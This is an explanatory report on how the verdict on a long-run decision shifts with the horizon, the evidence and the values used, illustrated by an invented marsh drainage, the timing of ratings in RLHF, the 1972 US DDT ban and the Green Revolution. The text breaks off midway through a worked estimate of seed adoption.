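# When to judge a long-run decision: policies, technologies and AI systems

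## What it means to judge a decision at a given date

People assess laws, technologies and public programmes many times over, and the assessments often disagree. A programme that looks like a success after five years can look like a mistake after thirty and sensible again after sixty. This problem arises when people judge choices with long-term effects in history, policy evaluation and ethics, and lately in the training of AI systems, which learn from people's ratings of their answers. This report therefore distinguishes the decision date, when someone made the choice with the evidence then available, from the judgment date, when someone assesses it.

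The best-known remark on the subject is attributed to Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier. The story goes that during President Richard Nixon's visit to China in February 1972, Zhou was asked about the effects of the French Revolution and answered that it was too early to say. Writers have repeated this as proof of a Chinese habit of thinking in centuries. They take him to have meant that 183 years was not long enough to judge.

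Zhou was almost certainly talking about the upheaval in France in May 1968, not the French Revolution. Chas Freeman, Nixon's interpreter on the trip, corrected the story at a panel discussion in Washington in June 2011. He then told W. Joseph Campbell, who writes on myths in journalism, that the context had made this "absolutely clear" (Campbell 2011, *‘Too early to say’*). Marginal Revolution's *It is too soon to tell* (2011) quotes the Financial Times report of the panel, which explains the confusion. Zhou was asked a question that mentioned the French Revolution and the Paris Commune, terms the students of 1968 had used for what they were doing. This account rests on one man's memory after 39 years, with some second-hand support. In *Zhou’s cryptic caution lost in translation* (2011), a fuller copy of the newspaper's article, the Australian scholar Geremie Barmé says that Chinese researchers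 with access to the foreign ministry's archives also found 1968 in the record.

So Zhou was declining to judge events less than four years old, which is ordinary caution. His answer is still ambiguous, whichever revolution he meant. It can be too early to judge because the effects have not arrived, because they have arrived but nobody yet knows enough about them, or because people have not decided which effects are good. These reasons may stop applying at different times.

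### Decision quality and outcome

Decision quality means how well a person chose given what they could know at the decision date, regardless of how the choice turned out. The Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain* gives the example of a driver who goes a year without insurance, which is a poor decision even if the driver has no accident.

Poker players separate the quality of a play from its result. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, describes their rule that the correct play is the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. A player who follows the rule at those odds will lose about 49 hands in a hundred. Players scornfully use the word "resulting" for treating those losses as mistakes, and psychologists call it outcome bias. Amstat News (2026),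 the magazine of the American Statistical Association, recommends auditing good outcomes as closely as bad ones, because an organisation that got lucky with a shaky process is likely to use it again.

The standard way to score a choice under uncertainty is by its expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism* works through a small medical case. A doctor can use procedure A, which causes ten minutes of pain with certainty, or procedure B, which causes no pain nine times in ten and twenty minutes of pain the tenth time. The expected pain under B is

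0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes,

against ten under A. The doctor chooses B, the patient turns out to be the unlucky one in ten, and the pain lasts twenty minutes. The outcome is worse than A would have given, and the doctor nonetheless chose well.

Philosophers can agree about how much pain there was in the story and still disagree about whether the doctor also acted rightly. Actual consequentialism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, makes the rightness of an act depend only on its actual consequences, not on those the agent foresaw or could have foreseen. On that view the doctor acted wrongly, though perhaps blamelessly. A rival view ranks acts by expected value, and on that view the doctor acted rightly.

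A poker player can judge a strategy by its winnings over thousands of hands, because luck averages out. But a country reforms its pensions once in a generation, so it has only one result to go on. That result is weak evidence of how good the decision was, but it is still evidence. If the planners had given it a one-in-a-thousand chance, there is reason to recheck their calculations.

### Compared with what

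The statement "The policy saved lives" is a comparison. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the consequences of an act are the things that happen if you do it rather than the alternatives. Stating a decision's outcome therefore means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the decision gone the other way. The doctor's case was unusual because the counterfactual was certain, at exactly ten minutes. The ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) observes that managers and ministers see only the results of the alternative they chose, often late.

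The verdict on a decision can depend heavily on which alternative it is compared with. Bovens and 't Hart (2016), in *Revisiting the study of policy failures*, discuss a home insulation subsidy that the Australian government introduced at the start of the global financial crisis. Within a few weeks, four young apprentices died by electrocution while installing insulation. The minister lost his job and the government closed the programme. Yet installers had done some 200,000 jobs in that period, and four deaths in 200,000 was better than the trade's average safety record. If the alternative is the same number of installations at the usual level of risk, the programme did well. If it is no subsidy, far fewer people would have been working in those roofs, and some of the four would presumably have lived. Both comparisons are sound, and neither is the only correct measure of the programme's outcome.

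Sometimes another country's history can stand in for the one that did not happen. In the early years of AIDS, Bovens and 't Hart write, most countries took similar measures against infected blood at roughly the same time. France had a limited number of infections but one of its worst post-war scandals, in which ministers resigned and a former prime minister ended up in a criminal court. In Spain the medical authorities were far less effective and many more people caught the virus who could have been protected, yet there was little or no political fallout. Anyone who compared France with Spain would have thought better of the French officials than the French public did. Such comparisons are imperfect because two countries differ in more than the one decision, and the more time passes after the decision, the less anyone can say about what would otherwise have happened.

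### Three questions in one

"When should we judge?" looks like a request for a single date. It contains three questions, and they can have different answers.

The horizon of an assessment is the last date whose effects count. In the 1970s and 1980s, several governments spent heavily to keep failing shipyards, car plants and steelworks open. Bovens and 't Hart call the spending strategically futile, but it saved jobs for a while, and the policies had wide support for as long as the jobs lasted. An assessment with an early horizon counts those jobs but leaves out most of what the spending failed to achieve. The American space shuttle's reputation changed several times. The shuttle was popular and seemed successful after its first flights in 1981, fell into disgrace after the Challenger explosion in 1986, partly recovered in the following years, and fell into disgrace again when Columbia broke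 up on re-entry in 2003.

A judge can also assess a decision either by what the decision-makers had reason to expect or by everything that has come to light since. Evaluators of public policy call these approaches *ex ante* assessment, which estimates a proposal's likely effects beforehand, and *ex post* assessment, which examines the results.

The last concerns the standard, the values by which a judge calls effects good or bad. McConnell, in *Policy Success, Policy Failure and Grey Areas In-Between*, notes that only people who think a policy's goal is desirable are likely to call achieving it a success. His example is the American programme of "rendition", under which agents handed terrorist suspects to other governments for interrogation. One of its architects declared the mission accomplished because the men were dead or in places from which they could not harm America. Amnesty International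 said that the programme violated international law. The two could agree about where the men were and still judge the programme differently. These standards existed at the same time, but a standard can also change, so that a later generation may condemn or admire what an earlier one did openly and with general approval.

### A drained marsh

An invented case shows each of the three questions separately. A coastal council has to decide whether to drain a marsh and rent it out as farmland. The counterfactual is to leave the marsh alone, which costs nothing and earns nothing. All sums are in thousands of pounds. Draining costs 100 at once, and the farms then bring in 10 a year. The council's engineers give two warnings. First, the sea has a one-in-ten chance of breaking through the new bank during its first twenty years, before it settles, which would cause 300 in damage. Second, drained peat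 shrinks, so from year 21 the pumps will cost 15 a year while the farms bring in 10. The town will have to keep pumping because families will be living on the land.

The council looks twenty years ahead, accepts the engineers' odds and counts only money. The expected value of draining is

20 × 10 − 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 70.

It drains the marsh.

Now extend the horizon to sixty years and leave everything else alone. The forty extra years bring a loss of 5 each, 200 in all, and the total falls to −130. Nobody has learned anything, since the engineers predicted the shrinkage at the start. The count merely runs on for longer, and it crosses zero in year 34. A very short horizon gives a bad verdict as well: after five years the farms have earned back only half the cost of the drains. With the horizon alone, then, the verdict goes from bad to good to bad. (These sums treat a pound in year 60 like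 a pound in year 1; a discount rate, which counts later effects for less, would change them.)

With the period back at twenty years, the verdict can still change if the evidence does. If the sea breaks through in year 12, a judge who uses what people know in year 20 replaces the one-in-ten risk with the flood itself and gets 200 − 100 − 300 = −200. This may be bad luck, like the doctor's, but later evidence can also show that the estimated odds were wrong from the beginning. If geologists dig in the marsh, find layers of sand from many earlier floods and conclude that the true chance was nearer one in two, then draining had an expected value of −50 on the day the council voted for it, whether or not a flood followed. (The break-even point is a chance of one in three.) Whether the council decided badly depends on whether its engineers could have been expected to dig, which is harder to judge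 fairly after the flood, when the danger seems to have been obvious all along.

The final case uses the engineers' original odds but a different standard. The council in year 0 regarded the marsh as waste ground. A later generation cares about wetlands and their birds, and counts a loss of 5 for every year without the marsh. Over twenty years that loss comes to 100, which reduces the council's 70 to −30. Everyone in year 0 knew that the birds would go, but they did not count it as a loss.

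| What changes | Horizon | Evidence | Standard | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the council's own sum) | 20 years | Year 0 | Money only | 70 | Good |
| Horizon | 60 years | Year 0 | Money only | −130 | Bad |
| Evidence | 20 years | Year 20, after the flood | Money only | −200 | Bad |
| Standard | 20 years | Year 0 | Money and wetland | −30 | Bad |

Three critics can therefore condemn the drainage for unrelated reasons, and answering one does not answer the others. Better engineering reports, for example, would not satisfy the critic who misses the birds.

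Two judges at the same date can be in different rows. A historian writing in year 60 can ask what the council could have known in year 0, count only the effects up to year 20, and apply the values of either generation. A judge in year 5 has less freedom, because choosing a sixty-year horizon means relying on forecasts for the remaining fifty-five years.

### From a rating to a reward

Developers of AI systems face a version of the same choice when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), currently the dominant way of fitting a language model's answers to what people want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest form in four steps. People rank different outputs of the model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people have ranked the same output, the developers combine their rankings. They use the results to build a reward model,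 which can give any output a score, called the reward. Then they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Rankings are enough because, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, only the difference between two rewards matters, so raters don't need a consistent absolute scale. The same person may still rate the same answer differently on different days, for example because their mood has changed or they have learned more. Someone who asks a chatbot which boiler to buy can rate the advice that afternoon, when it sounds sensible, or in the spring, after seeing the winter's bills. According to *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), RLHF relies mostly on immediate feedback, which people give at the end of an interaction, before they know its consequences. Developers can instead collect hindsight feedback by first showing raters real or simulated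 consequences. Either kind can go through the four steps, but the resulting rewards may favour different advice. Designers of such a system therefore have to decide when people rate outputs, in addition to the decisions Coyne lists, which are who does the rating, what instructions and checks to use, and how to combine the results.

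## DDT and the ban on it

DDT is a synthetic insecticide that armies first used on a large scale in the Second World War. There are at least two decisions about it to judge. Governments and farmers first chose to spray it widely, on bedroom walls as well as cotton fields. Then, in 1972, the United States government issued an order, usually called "the ban", that stopped most uses within the country. Opinion on both decisions has changed more than once, and many critics of the order have been mistaken about what it covered.

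### From the Nobel Prize to *Silent Spring*

Paul Müller, a chemist at the Swiss firm Geigy, discovered in 1939 how well DDT kills insects. It is cheap to make, works on many species and hardly dissolves in water, so it stays where people put it. Palmer (2016), in *The ban of DDT did not cause millions to die from malaria*, a self-published essay by a physician, points out that this stability is a drawback outdoors, where DDT persists in the environment and, because it dissolves in fat, accumulates along the food chain. In the 1940s the advantages were much easier to see. Allied forces used DDT with great success against the insects that carry typhus and malaria, and Müller won the 1948 Nobel Prize for medicine.

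In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a campaign to eradicate malaria worldwide. Workers were to spray the inside of every room in every house with DDT twice a year. According to an article in Prospect, a British magazine, a sprayed wall kept killing mosquitoes that landed on it for six months. The plan could work without killing every mosquito, because malaria dies out if each infected person passes it on to fewer than one other on average. The model was Sardinia, where indoor spraying ended malaria even though a massive outdoor campaign failed to exterminate the local mosquito. Health workers also tested the blood of people with suspected malaria and treated cases with cheap drugs such as chloroquine. The campaign eradicated malaria in several countries and greatly reduced it in many others, but WHO never extended it to sub-Saharan Africa, where the disease was worst.

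Some early accounts gave DDT too much credit. The Nation's *Don't Blame Environmentalists for Malaria* argues that swamp drainage and better housing had removed malaria from the United States before the government sprayed houses with DDT in 1947–51. One physician who took part in the spraying said "we kicked a dying dog", meaning that malaria was already disappearing.

Farmers, meanwhile, were using far more DDT than malaria control needed. The US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) puts peak American use at nearly 80 million pounds, in 1959. Government experts had been warning since the 1940s that DDT might harm birds and fish. Rachel Carson, a well-known science writer, brought these concerns to the public in *Silent Spring* (1962). She argued that overuse of pesticides threatened wildlife and human health, and could also make them less effective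 against malaria because insects would become resistant.

By 1971 American use of DDT had fallen to about 13 million pounds, so more than four-fifths of the fall from the peak came before the ban. EPA attributed the decline to insect resistance, better pesticides, public concern and government restrictions since 1969. This earlier decline matters when judging how much of what happened afterwards was due to the ban.

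### What the order of 1972 stopped

The order followed a long hearing. In April 1972 the hearing examiner recommended that farmers be allowed to keep using DDT for every purpose the Department of Agriculture considered essential. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, overruled him on 14 June.

In the opinion he published with the order, Ruckelshaus (1972, *Consolidated DDT Hearings*) weighed the risks of each use of DDT against its benefits. About 86% of the DDT in the hearing's sales figures was used on cotton. Cotton growers could get satisfactory yields with other chemicals, chiefly methyl parathion, which seemed to break down sooner and did not build up in the food chain. DDT caused tumours in mice and accumulated in people. Ruckelshaus called the possibility that it caused human cancer "remote and unquantifiable", but he saw no reason to run even that risk where a substitute would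 do the same job.

Methyl parathion could poison the people who sprayed it, and four had died around the time that tobacco growers began to use it. Ruckelshaus therefore delayed the order until 31 December so that officials could train farm workers. "Timing is a variable in that equation", he wrote of the balance between risk and benefit. The switch away from DDT was right in the long run but could have killed people within a few months, and he addressed both effects by choosing when the order took effect.

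The order ended the use of DDT on cotton, beans, peanuts, tomatoes and most other crops, as well as for mothproofing and against bats and mice. Growers of green peppers and onions, and people who stored sweet potatoes, could submit more evidence. EPA ended the last farm uses in April 1973, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973).

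The order still allowed public health officials to use DDT against insects that carry disease, quarantine officers to use it, and doctors to prescribe it for body lice. It did not apply to exports, and Ruckelshaus repeated an earlier statement that his agency would "not presume to regulate the felt necessities of other countries". The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, appealed against the public health exception, and manufacturers appealed against the rest of the order. A federal appeals court rejected both appeals, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974).

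### The treaty and the return to indoor spraying

The nearest thing to a worldwide ban came 29 years later with the Stockholm Convention of 2001, a treaty on chemicals that persist in the environment. It prohibits DDT for everything except disease control. Governments that want to use it must notify the treaty's secretariat, and the treaty calls for an eventual end to all use. The Nation reports that environmental groups at first supported a complete ban but changed their position once they learned that some countries relied on DDT against malaria.

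In 2006 WHO announced a renewed commitment to spraying DDT indoors. Critics of the ban took this as an admission of error, but Prospect calls the announcement little more than a restatement of long-standing policy and says the new head of WHO's malaria programme made it to placate critics close to the Bush administration. It also helped to raise money, particularly from the American government. The following year WHO concluded that long-lasting insecticide-treated bed nets were more cost-effective than DDT in areas where malaria spreads fastest.

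DDT is still legal for disease control, though governments are using less of it. *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* (van den Berg, Manuweera and Konradsen, 2017) reports that world use fell from 5,388 tonnes in 2001 to 3,772 in 2014, with India by far the largest user. Members of the Stockholm Convention decided in 2025 that countries which rely on DDT may need to continue using it "only in very specific settings", until they have affordable alternatives that work locally. They will review the matter again in 2027, according to the convention's notice for its *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT*, scheduled for September 2026. Several countries have withdrawn from the register of DDT users.

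### The charge that the ban cost millions of lives

In 1971, before the ban was ordered, Thomas Jukes, a chemist who defended DDT, predicted that an American ban would create a worldwide prejudice against the chemical, bring down the campaign against malaria and cost lives. Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* traces how the idea spread. A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) claims that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler, and in 2007, the centenary of Carson's birth, several think tanks and magazines took up the accusation.

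In *How Rachel Carson Cost Millions of People Their Lives* (The Daily Beast, 2017), the paediatrician Paul Offit argues that tens of millions of people, mostly small children, have died unnecessarily since the mid-1970s for lack of DDT. He reports that more than two million people in Nepal had malaria when spraying began in 1960. By 1968 the number was 2,500, and life expectancy had risen from 28 years to 42. When countries lost DDT, he writes, annual cases in South Africa rose from 8,500 to 42,000 and deaths from 22 to 320, while cases in India rose from 60,000 in 1962 to six million by the late 1970s.

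On this argument, the American order could do harm abroad even without legal force there. A poor country's health ministry may depend on foreign donors for its insecticide, and a treaty exemption for DDT is of little help if the donors won't pay for it. There is good evidence that this happened. Allan Schapira of WHO said that donors sometimes insisted on another insecticide even where the government wanted DDT and the evidence favoured it. Trade could have a similar effect. The Nation quotes a leaked e-mail in which a manager at Bayer, which sold more expensive insecticides, supported a European ban on farm imports from countries that used DDT. On this view, the American ban damaged DDT's reputation, and people died as a result in places far from the cotton fields that Ruckelshaus was considering.

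### Sri Lanka before the ban

Sri Lanka is a good test of the charge because the dates are clear. The island, then called Ceylon, had suffered terrible epidemics before DDT existed. In 1934 both monsoons failed and the main rivers shrank to pools, where the local malaria mosquito bred all summer. Nearly a third of the population fell ill, and almost 80,000 people died before the rains returned in late 1935. According to a history quoted by Palmer, the epidemic was so severe because mosquitoes had fared poorly in the preceding years, which left unusually many children who had never caught malaria and had no immunity.

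After the war, DDT spraying reduced malaria from millions of cases to 29 in 1964, by Prospect's count. (Offit gives a low point of 17.) The government declared victory and suspended spraying. WHO called the eradication programme an international achievement without parallel in public health. Then malaria came back, with half a million cases in 1968–69 according to Prospect and 1.5 million in all according to Offit. The government went back to DDT, but farmers had used so much of it that mosquitoes had become resistant. In the mid-1970s the country switched to another insecticide, malathion.

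The American order cannot have caused an epidemic that came three years before it. Sri Lanka had stopped spraying DDT because the campaign seemed to have succeeded, and it was able to resume when it wanted to. Someone judging the campaign in 1964 would have called it a triumph, but by 1969 half a million people were ill. Before WHO began its campaign, critics had objected that partial success could replace constant malaria, to which surviving adults are partly immune, with epidemics among people who have lost that protection, but WHO overruled them. Because the danger was foreseeable, the decision to stop spraying can be faulted for its quality as well as its outcome.

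### Malaria after 1972

Offit is wrong about India, the largest case in his list. He writes that India was "no longer able to use DDT" when its cases rose to six million, but Palmer states that India has never stopped using it, which means the resurgence happened while the country still had DDT. *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* reports that India used 4,253 of the roughly 5,200 tonnes used worldwide in 2005.

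Resistance better explains much of the resurgence. Spraying kills the susceptible insects and leaves those with protective mutations to breed. These mutations make DDT bind less well to its target in the insects' nerves or help their bodies break it down faster. House spraying has this effect to some extent, but spraying whole farming districts affects many more mosquitoes. Researchers saw the first resistance in 1946, and by 1972 nineteen species of malaria mosquito were resistant, according to The Nation. By 1957, some mosquitoes in Venezuela were avoiding sprayed walls and biting people outdoors. In 1969, three years before the American order, WHO's governing assembly concluded that worldwide malaria eradication was not feasible.

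Palmer suggests that restrictions on farm use may even have helped malaria control by slowing the spread of resistance to DDT. That is plausible for a country like Sri Lanka, but the 1972 order deserves little direct credit, because it removed DDT from fields in the United States, where malaria was no longer a problem.

In Africa, where most deaths from malaria occur, there had been only local and regional projects, and governments abandoned many of them after a few years. Steve Milloy, a campaigner for DDT, nevertheless ran a "malaria clock" that blamed the ban for every death from malaria since 1972. This implies that nobody would have died of malaria if American cotton growers had been allowed to keep using DDT. A sensible comparison would count only the deaths that extra indoor spraying could have prevented, in places where mosquitoes were still susceptible to DDT and somebody would have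 paid for the work.

That number may be large but is hard to estimate. Malaria covered a much smaller part of the world in 2007 than in 1900, but many countries, notably India, had far more cases in 2007 than in the 1960s. Even the number of cases worldwide is very uncertain. Palmer cites an estimate of 450 million for 2007 and notes that others are much higher or lower.

South Africa's experience supports a more modest version of the charge. Switching from DDT to another insecticide may have caused about 300 more deaths a year there, if Offit's figures are right and the switch explains the whole increase. South Africa went back to DDT in 2000, so a government with its own money could do so, but Schapira's account suggests that poorer governments sometimes could not. DDT's bad reputation therefore probably led to deaths in some places, but this evidence doesn't come close to showing that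 the 1972 order caused millions of them.

### The birds of prey

Some benefits of the ban also took years to appear. DDT becomes more concentrated at each step up the food chain, and birds of prey are at the top. DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, thins their eggshells, so fewer chicks hatch. Ruckelshaus had listed eggshell thinning among his findings, but he could not know how far the birds would recover.

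An EPA press release of August 1975 announced that a new report had confirmed the data behind the ban and found the situation improving. According to a later release, eagles and other birds had thrived since 1972. The theory of eggshell thinning would predict this recovery, but American use of DDT had been falling since 1959, so the recovery does not show how much the ban contributed.

This evidence has changed opinion more than the argument about malaria has. Offit, despite his criticism, says Carson was right about wildlife and that banning DDT in agriculture was "reasonable."

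### Blood from the 1960s

Ruckelshaus found in 1972 that there was no adequate evidence on whether DDT causes cancer in humans, and he thought researchers were unlikely ever to obtain it. Cancer takes decades to develop, and almost everyone had some DDT in their body, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. But the Child Health and Development Studies had already stored frozen blood samples that could be used to study the question. The samples came from pregnant women enrolled around Oakland, California, between 1959 and 1967, when American use of DDT was near its peak.

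In *DDT and Breast Cancer in Young Women*, Cohn, Wolff and colleagues (2007) measured DDT in the blood of 129 of the mothers who had developed breast cancer before the age of 50. They compared each with another mother born in the same year who was free of the disease at that age. High DDT levels were associated with about five times the odds of breast cancer, but only among women who were under 14 in 1945, when DDT came into wide use. Most earlier studies had found no association. Cohn and colleagues attribute this to two differences: those researchers had usually drawn blood from older women, long after the heaviest exposure, and had measured DDE instead of DDT.

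The fivefold figure is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.7 to 17.1. Tarone (2008), in *DDT and Breast Cancer*, objected that the result appeared only after the researchers had restricted the sample to women born after 1931 and adjusted for *o,p′*-DDT, a minor ingredient of the commercial product. The researchers had planned from the start to examine age at exposure, which answers part of the objection, but the result's dependence on the adjustment is still a weakness.

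Cohn, La Merrill and colleagues (2015) then studied the daughters, whose exposure had begun in the womb. Of some 9,300 daughters, 118 had developed breast cancer by age 52. *DDT Exposure in Utero and Breast Cancer* compares them with 354 daughters of the same ages who had not. Daughters whose mothers were in the top quarter for *o,p′*-DDT had 3.7 times the odds of cancer of those in the bottom quarter, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 9.0. The mothers' weight, race, age and own history of breast cancer did not explain the difference. But the same ingredient had been associated with a lower risk of cancer in the mothers themselves, so the later study does not simply confirm the earlier one. *o,p′*-DDT acts as a very weak oestrogen, so it could affect a fetus differently from an adult. Cohn, La Merrill and colleagues called for experiments to establish the cause.

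The third generation had also been exposed, because a girl's egg cells form before she is born and DDT in her pregnant mother's blood can reach them. *Grandmaternal perinatal serum DDT in relation to granddaughter early menarche* (Cirillo, La Merrill and colleagues, 2021) studied granddaughters with a median age of 26. It had complete data on 258 sets of grandmother, mother and granddaughter for obesity and 235 for age at first period. According to Weil's summary in *Breast Cancer And DDT?*, granddaughters whose grandmothers had higher levels of DDT had two to three times the risk of obesity and were twice as likely to start menstruating before the age of 11. The granddaughters were too young for the researchers to study breast cancer, and that evidence will take at least another twenty years.

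These are observational studies of one group of Californian families. The review *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* counts more than 500 epidemiological studies of DDT or DDE and breast cancer, with mixed results. The Californian studies deserve more weight than most because they measured exposure when it happened, but DDT has still not been proven to cause cancer in humans.

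Even so, these findings make the order look better justified than it did in 1975. Ruckelshaus had relied on tumours in mice and on the danger of an unknown risk, and the evidence from people that began to arrive 35 years later supports his concern. The implications for malaria control are less clear. Indoor spraying also exposes girls and pregnant women, so a health ministry has a new reason to prefer an alternative that works equally well. Where no such alternative exists, the danger from malaria is immediate and, in Palmer's judgment, far greater than the danger from DDT.

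| Date | Common verdict on DDT | Verdict on the ban | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1950 | A miracle insecticide | None yet | Wartime success against typhus and malaria; Müller's Nobel Prize |
| 1975 | A danger to wildlife and perhaps to people, and less effective against malaria than before | Justified, according to EPA and the appeals court | *Silent Spring*, eggshell thinning, tumours in mice, resistant mosquitoes |
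| 2005 | Useful indoors against malaria, and unfairly shunned | Blamed by a vocal group of critics for millions of deaths | Malaria's resurgence, South Africa's return to DDT, complaints about donors |
| Now | Acceptable for disease control in a few settings, until alternatives are ready | Widely accepted for farming; its effect on malaria still disputed | Bed nets, the recovery of birds, the Californian studies, closer attention to what the order had exempted |

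## The Green Revolution

The Green Revolution, which began in the mid-1960s, was the spread of new varieties of wheat, rice and other food crops, along with the fertiliser and irrigation they needed, through Asia, Latin America and, much later, Africa. Like DDT, it led to a Nobel Prize before most of its effects had appeared. Economists have since traced some of those effects over several decades, but they and their critics still disagree about how much difference the new seeds made.

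### Short wheat and short rice

Traditional wheat and rice grow tall and tend to topple over when heavily fertilised. Breeders avoided this with "semi-dwarf" varieties, which have short, stiff stalks. According to *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021), these varieties yielded more because they put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves, and because they stayed upright under large doses of fertiliser.

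The wheat came from a programme in Mexico that the Rockefeller Foundation had funded since the 1940s. Its breeders worked first on resistance to leaf rust, a crop disease, and turned to short stalks in the mid-1950s. Norman Borlaug, the lead scientist, took seeds to India in 1963, and India and Pakistan released semi-dwarf wheats to their farmers in 1965. The rice came from the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, which opened in 1960. In the early years, its breeders averaged over 2,500 crosses a year, while India's national rice programme had been making a few dozen. The donors acted partly for humanitarian reasons and partly for political ones, since they feared rural revolutions in Asia and Latin America. They made the varieties freely available, and farmers could save the seed and share it with neighbours.

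By 1970 farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat. In northern India the share of rice land planted with new varieties rose from an average of 11% in 1965–69 to 82% in 1975–79 (Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues, 2020, *The Green Revolution and Infant Mortality in India*). The north had canals from the colonial period, and as electricity reached the villages, farmers could also pump groundwater from tube wells, which let them decide when and how much to irrigate. In the eastern states, where most farmers depended on rain, the share was about 25% in the early stages.

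The praise came quickly because many people had expected a catastrophe. Drought struck India in 1965–67, imports of American wheat were rising, and Paul Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Instead, Indian cereal production grew from 70 million tons in 1961 to 93 million in 1970, and the predicted famine did not happen. Borlaug received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, only five years after India released the wheat, so the prize could reflect little more than a few good harvests and the fear that had preceded them.

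### Complaints from the fields

Even people who worked on the new crops came to accept some of the criticism. Discover Magazine's *Framing the Green Revolution* quotes Robert Zeigler, then head of the rice institute, as writing that the shortcomings were becoming clear by the late 1970s and early 1980s. He named overuse of pesticides and fertiliser, and rural changes that benefited many people but left some worse off, especially on poor land. Left-wing academics described the Green Revolution as a way for capitalist governments and multinational companies to subjugate small farmers. Environmental objections had entered the mainstream by the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro.

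The release dates of new crop varieties are good evidence for the complaint about inequality. Wheat, rice and maize farmers could plant new varieties from 1965 or 1966. The first comparable varieties of millet came in 1982, sorghum in 1983 and cassava in 1984, and even then the gains from millet and sorghum were modest. Much of Africa depends on these three crops. Breeders could build on decades of research from rich countries on wheat, rice and maize, but had much less to build on for the others.

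Fertiliser and pesticides harmed people as well as wildlife. Brainerd and Menon studied farm chemicals in Indian water using regional differences in planting seasons, which meant that babies conceived at different times of year were exposed to different concentrations. Higher exposure in the first month was associated with more infant deaths and lower height and weight for age, and the effects were largest among the children of poor, uneducated rural women.

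The evidence on water is more anecdotal. In the Institute of Development Studies' *Reflections on the Green Revolution* (2019), a researcher describes villages in northern Tamil Nadu where farmers began growing three rice crops a year after the new varieties arrived. Most have stopped because their wells are drying up. One landowner said his district had almost turned into a river delta and was now "turning into a desert". Farmers there partly blame deep boreholes drilled by property developers, so rice cannot account for all the lost water. In Punjab, the researcher heard mostly about pests, pesticides and disease, but those conversations were in the cotton belt, and cotton was not one of the Green Revolution's food crops.

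### The price of a ten-year delay

Gollin and colleagues relied on the dates when international institutes released new varieties of each crop, which no single developing country controlled. Simply comparing countries that adopted the new seeds with countries that did not would be misleading, because a government that organises its farmers well probably does other things well too.

They first compared crop yields within each of 90 developing countries between 1945 and 2010. The comparison covered sixteen crops for which the institutes had released high-yielding varieties, and nine minor ones, such as quinoa and taro, that breeders had mostly ignored. Before a release, a crop's yield followed the same trend as the yields of other crops in the same country. Ten years after the release, it was on average 9% higher relative to them, and after forty years it was 75% higher. The gain built up slowly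 because farmers adopted the seeds gradually and breeders kept improving them.

The second step was to calculate how much each country stood to gain from the crops it already grew in the early 1960s:

yield multiplier for a country = sum over its crops of (share of the crop in output before 1965 × yield multiplier of that crop).

After a release, cereal yields grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster, and root crop yields about 0.9 points faster. At those average rates, a country that grew only wheat would have had a multiplier of about 1.80 by 2010, after 45 years, and one that grew only cassava would have had about 1.26, after 26 years. The average across actual countries was 1.44, a gain of 44% with land and labour held constant.

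Gollin and colleagues then tested whether countries with high multipliers also did better in other respects. Incomes in countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize had grown at about the same pace as elsewhere before 1965, and began to grow faster about ten years later. Higher yields let people leave farming for more productive work. They also seem to have reduced cropland, or at least slowed its growth, as Borlaug had predicted.

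The effect on population is less intuitive. Where yields rose, fewer infants and adults died, but women also had fewer children, and the fall in births was the larger of the two. A slower Green Revolution would therefore have meant more people and less income for each of them. The estimates for the developing world in 2010 are:

| Alternative history | Crop yields | Income per person | Population |
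|---|---|---|---|
| Green Revolution ten years later | −15% | −17% | +4% |
| Twenty-five years later | −33% | −36% | +10% |
| No Green Revolution | −49% | −51% | +18% |

The ten-year delay would have lowered income per person in 2010 by $1,273 and added 223 million people to the population. The output lost since 1965 would total $83 trillion, roughly a year of the world's production today. Gollin and colleagues prefer the scenarios with a delay to the one with no Green Revolution, because commercial breeders or national institutes would probably have developed improved crops eventually. China's experience supports this assumption. *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chinese breeders spread a hybrid maize from 1949 and developed better hybrids in the 1960s, although they also borrowed heavily from abroad.

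These figures are uncertain, and they omit environmental damage and the effects of trade on world prices. While writing early drafts, Gollin also sat on a panel that assessed the work of the international institutes. Other economists, whose work on infant deaths comes next, mention a similarly designed study that found no gain in national income, because manufacturing shrank as farming grew. The gain in yields is well supported, but the estimated gain in income depends more on the choice of method.

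### Infants who survived

Von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues (2020), in *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution*, examined the survival of about 600,000 children born between 1961 and 2000 in rural parts of 37 countries. Surveyors had asked women about every child they had borne, including those who died. For most of these places nobody had recorded who planted which seeds, so the researchers estimated it from two other facts: what people grew locally, and how far the new varieties of each crop had spread through the country. Suppose that a village grows 60% wheat and 40% millet, in a year when half the country's wheat and a tenth of its millet are new varieties. The estimate for that village is

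0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%.

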